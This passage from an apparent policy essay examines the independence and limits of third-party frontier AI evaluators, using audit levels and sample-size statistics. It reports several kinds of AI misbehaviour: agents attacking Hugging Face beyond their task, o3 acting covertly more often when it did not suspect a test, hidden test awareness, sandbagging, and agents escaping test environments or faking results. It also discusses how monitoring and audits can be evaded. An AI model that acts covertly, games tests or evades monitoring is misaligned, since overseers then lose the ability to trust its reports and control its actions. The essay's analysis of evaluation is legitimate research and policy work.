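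Some critics suspect a different bias. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both have roots in the movement. An evaluator with this background might be too quick to say that nobody can verify a model's safety, because it wants stricter rules, whereas an industry proxy would want looser ones.

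### What developers still control

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the most capable models they used internally, and gave it confidential information and the models' raw "chains of thought", the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' defences.

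The companies could not veto this report, whereas OpenAI had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. But any company could withdraw from the exercise without METR announcing it, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

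METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and it admits that this influenced the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions, such as which removals to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these admissions make the report more credible because METR had little to gain from them. They also show that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company even when that company doesn't pay it.

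OpenAI had even more control over an investigation that summer. During internal cybersecurity tests, a swarm of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI research group, study the incident over six days, and they published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. No law required OpenAI to allow the investigation. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company dictated the terms and released data on only one week of the agents' operation. If so, the investigators might not know how far the operation went, even if they were right about everything they saw.

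### What Apollo wants to see inside the models

A more basic difficulty, discussed in Apollo's May 2026 paper, is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI measured how often OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly, for instance by withholding relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they deleted passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test. In another part of the experiment, inserting such passages reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

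Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation between suspicion and good behavior. Editing a model's reasoning might disturb the model in other ways, but the two changes had opposite effects, as Apollo Research's explanation predicts.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its chain of thought. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model put the suspicion into words. An evaluator who could see only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

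Apollo wants outside evaluators to have several kinds of access:

- the raw chain of thought
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards, which may reveal tendencies that safety training hides
- permission to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further
- the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and producing an answer
- where a developer has a way to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, the use of that method

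Apollo would require a developer to give outside evaluators the same access as its own safety team, unless it could show that they did not need it or had an equally good alternative. This is a good way to judge claims of infeasibility. If Anthropic's staff can suppress test awareness in a model, the method is technically possible. Anthropic could still object to sharing it because of security or cost, but it would have to argue those points openly.

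Access would not guarantee an answer, though. Anthropic used a newer technique that translates a model's activations into text and found signs of unspoken test awareness 16% of the time. Nobody has an independent record of what a model really suspected, so it is hard to tell which technique is more accurate. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning. Apollo makes a good case that outsiders who see only answers will miss things, but its case that full access would let them catch those things is weaker.

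Models may also react to the identity of the tester. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by the non-profit lab Transluce that varied who appeared to be asking while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the requests appeared to come from employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their reasoning, but newer ones do not. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

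### Four levels of assurance

Whether an audit can verify a claim depends partly on how much the auditor has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and the auditor relies less on trust in the company at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, including its chain of thought, plus some internal documents and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Achievable now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
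| 2. Moderate | Several systems over months, with a partial view of their workings, internal logs and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and secret training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | All models, records and relevant staff over several years, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
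| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. No audit available in January 2026 could rule out deception, so a law requiring auditors to do so would have been impossible to enforce, although a law requiring a level 1 audit would have been feasible. The objection that "AI audits are not ready" is therefore too vague to be useful unless the speaker names the level.

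METR's exercise with the four companies suggests that practice has since moved beyond level 1 in some respects. METR saw several companies' models and confidential information about how each company used and monitored AI internally. But its assessment window lasted only a month, whereas a level 2 audit takes several months.

The proposal also criticises audits that the audited company pays for. It recommends that payment never depend on the result, but says this is not enough, since an auditor may still hope for more work. At level 3, the money would have to come from elsewhere, and the proposal suggests insurers, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. It calls for progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026, but recommends none in particular because there has been little research on how well they work. The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat is some evidence for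 the pool.

An auditor would struggle to diversify its income in such a small market. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. If all clients paid the same amount, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there are few frontier developers. The proposal concedes that AI may need a higher threshold, but raising it would not make the auditor less dependent.

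*Frontier AI Auditing* admits that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. The admission is more believable because many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would benefit if audits became common, so they had little commercial reason to make it. But the paper also uses the admission to argue for research funding, some of which those organisations could receive.

### Why three million clean tests are not enough

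Suppose a regulator required a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that its model causes a certain serious failure less than once in a million uses. By the rule that gave the sample volumes for ballast water, the number of independent trials with no failures must be at least

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{0.000001} = 3{,}000{,}000$$

where $p$ is the permitted failure rate. If the tester found one failure, it would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim. The next table shows how much weaker the conclusion is after fewer trials, assuming that people use the model 100 million times a day.

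| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

To finish three million trials in three weeks, a tester would have to complete about 100 a minute, day and night. That is feasible for short questions with automatic marking. If each trial took an AI agent ten hours, about 60,000 agents would have to run at once. At $1 per trial, the bill would be $3 million, at least five times the estimated cost of a whole level 1 audit.

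The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. Suppose a model always fails on one request in a million and never on the others. A tester who wrote 3,000 different questions and asked each one 1,000 times would have only about a 0.3% chance of including a request that causes the failure, and repeating the questions more often would not raise that chance.

The problem is much worse when models recognise tests. If a model recognised 90% of the trials and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 300,000 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour. They would support a failure rate of one in 100,000, which is ten times the rate the regulator allows. If the model recognised every trial, even a billion clean results would be no evidence of how it behaves in real use. The tester usually does not know which case applies.

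A tester could try to correct for this using the o3 experiment, in which covert action was about 1.8 times as common after the researchers removed the model's reasoning about tests. If that ratio held for every model and every failure, 5.5 million clean trials would be enough. But there is no reason to expect it to hold for a newer model or a rarer and more serious failure.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Random samples of real conversations would do this and be representative. Steinhardt objects that they do not reveal new problems before they happen. Such sampling cannot help a regulator that wants proof before release.

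The calculation also assumes that users do not try to make the model fail. If 1,000 people each try 1,000 ways to get around a safeguard, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Anyone who succeeds can publish the method, which may then work nearly every time for others. The average failure rate in ordinary use could stay below one in a million while a criminal who copies the method succeeds on the first attempt.

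Compliance with this requirement therefore cannot feasibly be verified for a general-purpose model, and evaluators who say so are right. A regulator could still limit what an AI agent is allowed to do, so that a failure causes less damage, and have outsiders test the limits. It could also require systems that detect misbehaviour. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in early 2026, and employees of METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI later in the year. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such tests cannot prove that a system is safe either, but they reveal specific faults that a developer can fix and an outsider can recheck.

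### What evaluators ask governments to do

An evaluator that cannot verify something could ask for a weaker rule, more access or more time. Developers have an interest in weaker rules and often resist giving more access, so an evaluator's request helps show whether it speaks for them. The table classifies these evaluators' main public statements.

| Statement | What could not be shown | What the evaluator wanted |
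|---|---|---|
| AISI, before February 2025 | That a system is safe | More time to develop the science |
| METR, January 2025 | That testing before release is an adequate way to manage risk | Attention to risks that arise before release |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, January 2026 | That a company is not deceiving its auditor | More access, plus time and money to develop stronger audits |
| Apollo Research, May 2026 | That a model is not hiding harmful aims, judging only by what it writes | More access |
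| METR, July 2026 | Why an AI agent misbehaved | More access |

None of these is a request for a weaker rule. The AI Security Institute (AISI) came closest to saying something that companies could use. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it called the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. It also admitted that it was a long way from being able to draw out everything a model can do. But it described outside tests as critical for encouraging companies to improve safety, and its conclusion was about how to interpret the results. AISI is a government body that doesn't sell certification, so it had little to lose by admitting these limits.

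A developer could also misuse METR's objection to relying on tests before release by quoting it against a law that requires such tests. METR argued that a model can be dangerous before the public ever uses it, which is a reason to examine models earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a later, even more demanding request. METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

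METR's formal submissions to governments follow the same pattern. Its website lists responses to five American consultations between 2023 and 2025 but none on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In 2024, for example, it suggested that US government guidance cover in more detail how to draw out a model's capabilities and build robust safeguards. AVERI's request for clearer auditing provisions in the FRONTIER Act also fits.

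Evaluators gave the US Senate similar advice on 30 September 2026. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done. Apollo's chief executive was more alarmed, warning in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and urging senators to act before models learn to hide deception.

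Campaigners for stricter control of AI have also used evaluators' admissions to ask for more access. METR warned that its test of o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quoted this warning to argue that evaluators need access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to the developer's infrastructure.

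This record is good evidence that the leading evaluators are not industry proxies, but evaluators have had few occasions to ask for an exemption because there are still few binding rules for frontier models. Their requests for more access also serve their own business interests.

Pressure from developers is also more likely to affect an evaluator's reports on particular companies than its views on policy. METR admitted softening its public report, but nothing suggests that it has softened its policy advice. The studies of auditors in Gujarat and the United States suggested a similar difference.

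### The industry's own position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says third parties can check a developer's tests, apply their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. But it wants assessments only "where appropriate", and insists that they complement internal work rather than replace it. Developers would decide when to involve an outsider and how deeply.

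The Forum and the evaluators disagree most clearly about access. The Forum wants to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights. Apollo wants access to activations and permission to fine-tune models. The Forum also accepts that staff who are sufficiently independent of the developer's testing team can do some of the open-ended assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* says internal audits cannot replace outside ones because, on their own, they are not independent enough to be credible.

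At one point the Forum warns that exactly reproducing a developer's tests "may prove to be infeasible" if this would reveal sensitive information or require infrastructure that the developer cannot share securely. The infrastructure problem may be technical, but keeping the information confidential is a choice, since the developer has already run the test and could let an outsider repeat it. Confidentiality may be worth protecting, but a regulator should treat its loss as a drawback to be weighed, rather than as evidence that reproducing the test is infeasible.

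The security concern has a real basis. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a similar theft could be disastrous if an evaluator held the weights of an unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes secure environments in which auditors can run tests without being able to copy the model. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Developers can therefore reasonably ask for time to build secure access, though this does not justify refusing access permanently.

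Not all companies are as cautious as the Forum. In testimony in May 2026, OpenAI backed compulsory audits in Illinois, the first time it had supported such a requirement in a state bill, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). It also withdrew its support for another bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. As more developers offer access, an evaluator's request for it becomes weaker evidence of independence.

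Working inside a company could also make an evaluator less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the plan was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo thinks auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors need to talk to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Rotating auditors regularly might keep the benefits of close contact while reducing the risk.

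Amodei would let Anthropic remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material from published findings, but not findings that were simply unfavourable. Outside readers could not tell whether the company had followed this rule. A second evaluator with access to the full text could check, as METR did when it reviewed the redactions in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

The EU has already gone further than the Forum would like. Industry commenters on drafts of its code of practice asked for outside assessment to be voluntary and objected to giving evaluators unrestricted access to models. The final code requires outside evaluation of some models, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, welcomed that requirement. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Apollo wants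 the EU to issue guidelines on how much access an outside evaluator should receive. Like the English building inspectors, it hopes to change what a rule means through interpretation, but it has asked the authorities openly and wants a stricter reading.

The code also excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones. The Forum says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, a claim that would help a developer seeking to use this exception. *Frontier AI Auditing* agrees that there are too few people for audits at the highest levels, but expects that broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable. The European AI Office could check whether the exception applies by asking developers which evaluators they approached, and asking those evaluators whether they refused because they lacked staff or because the developer offered too little time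 or access.
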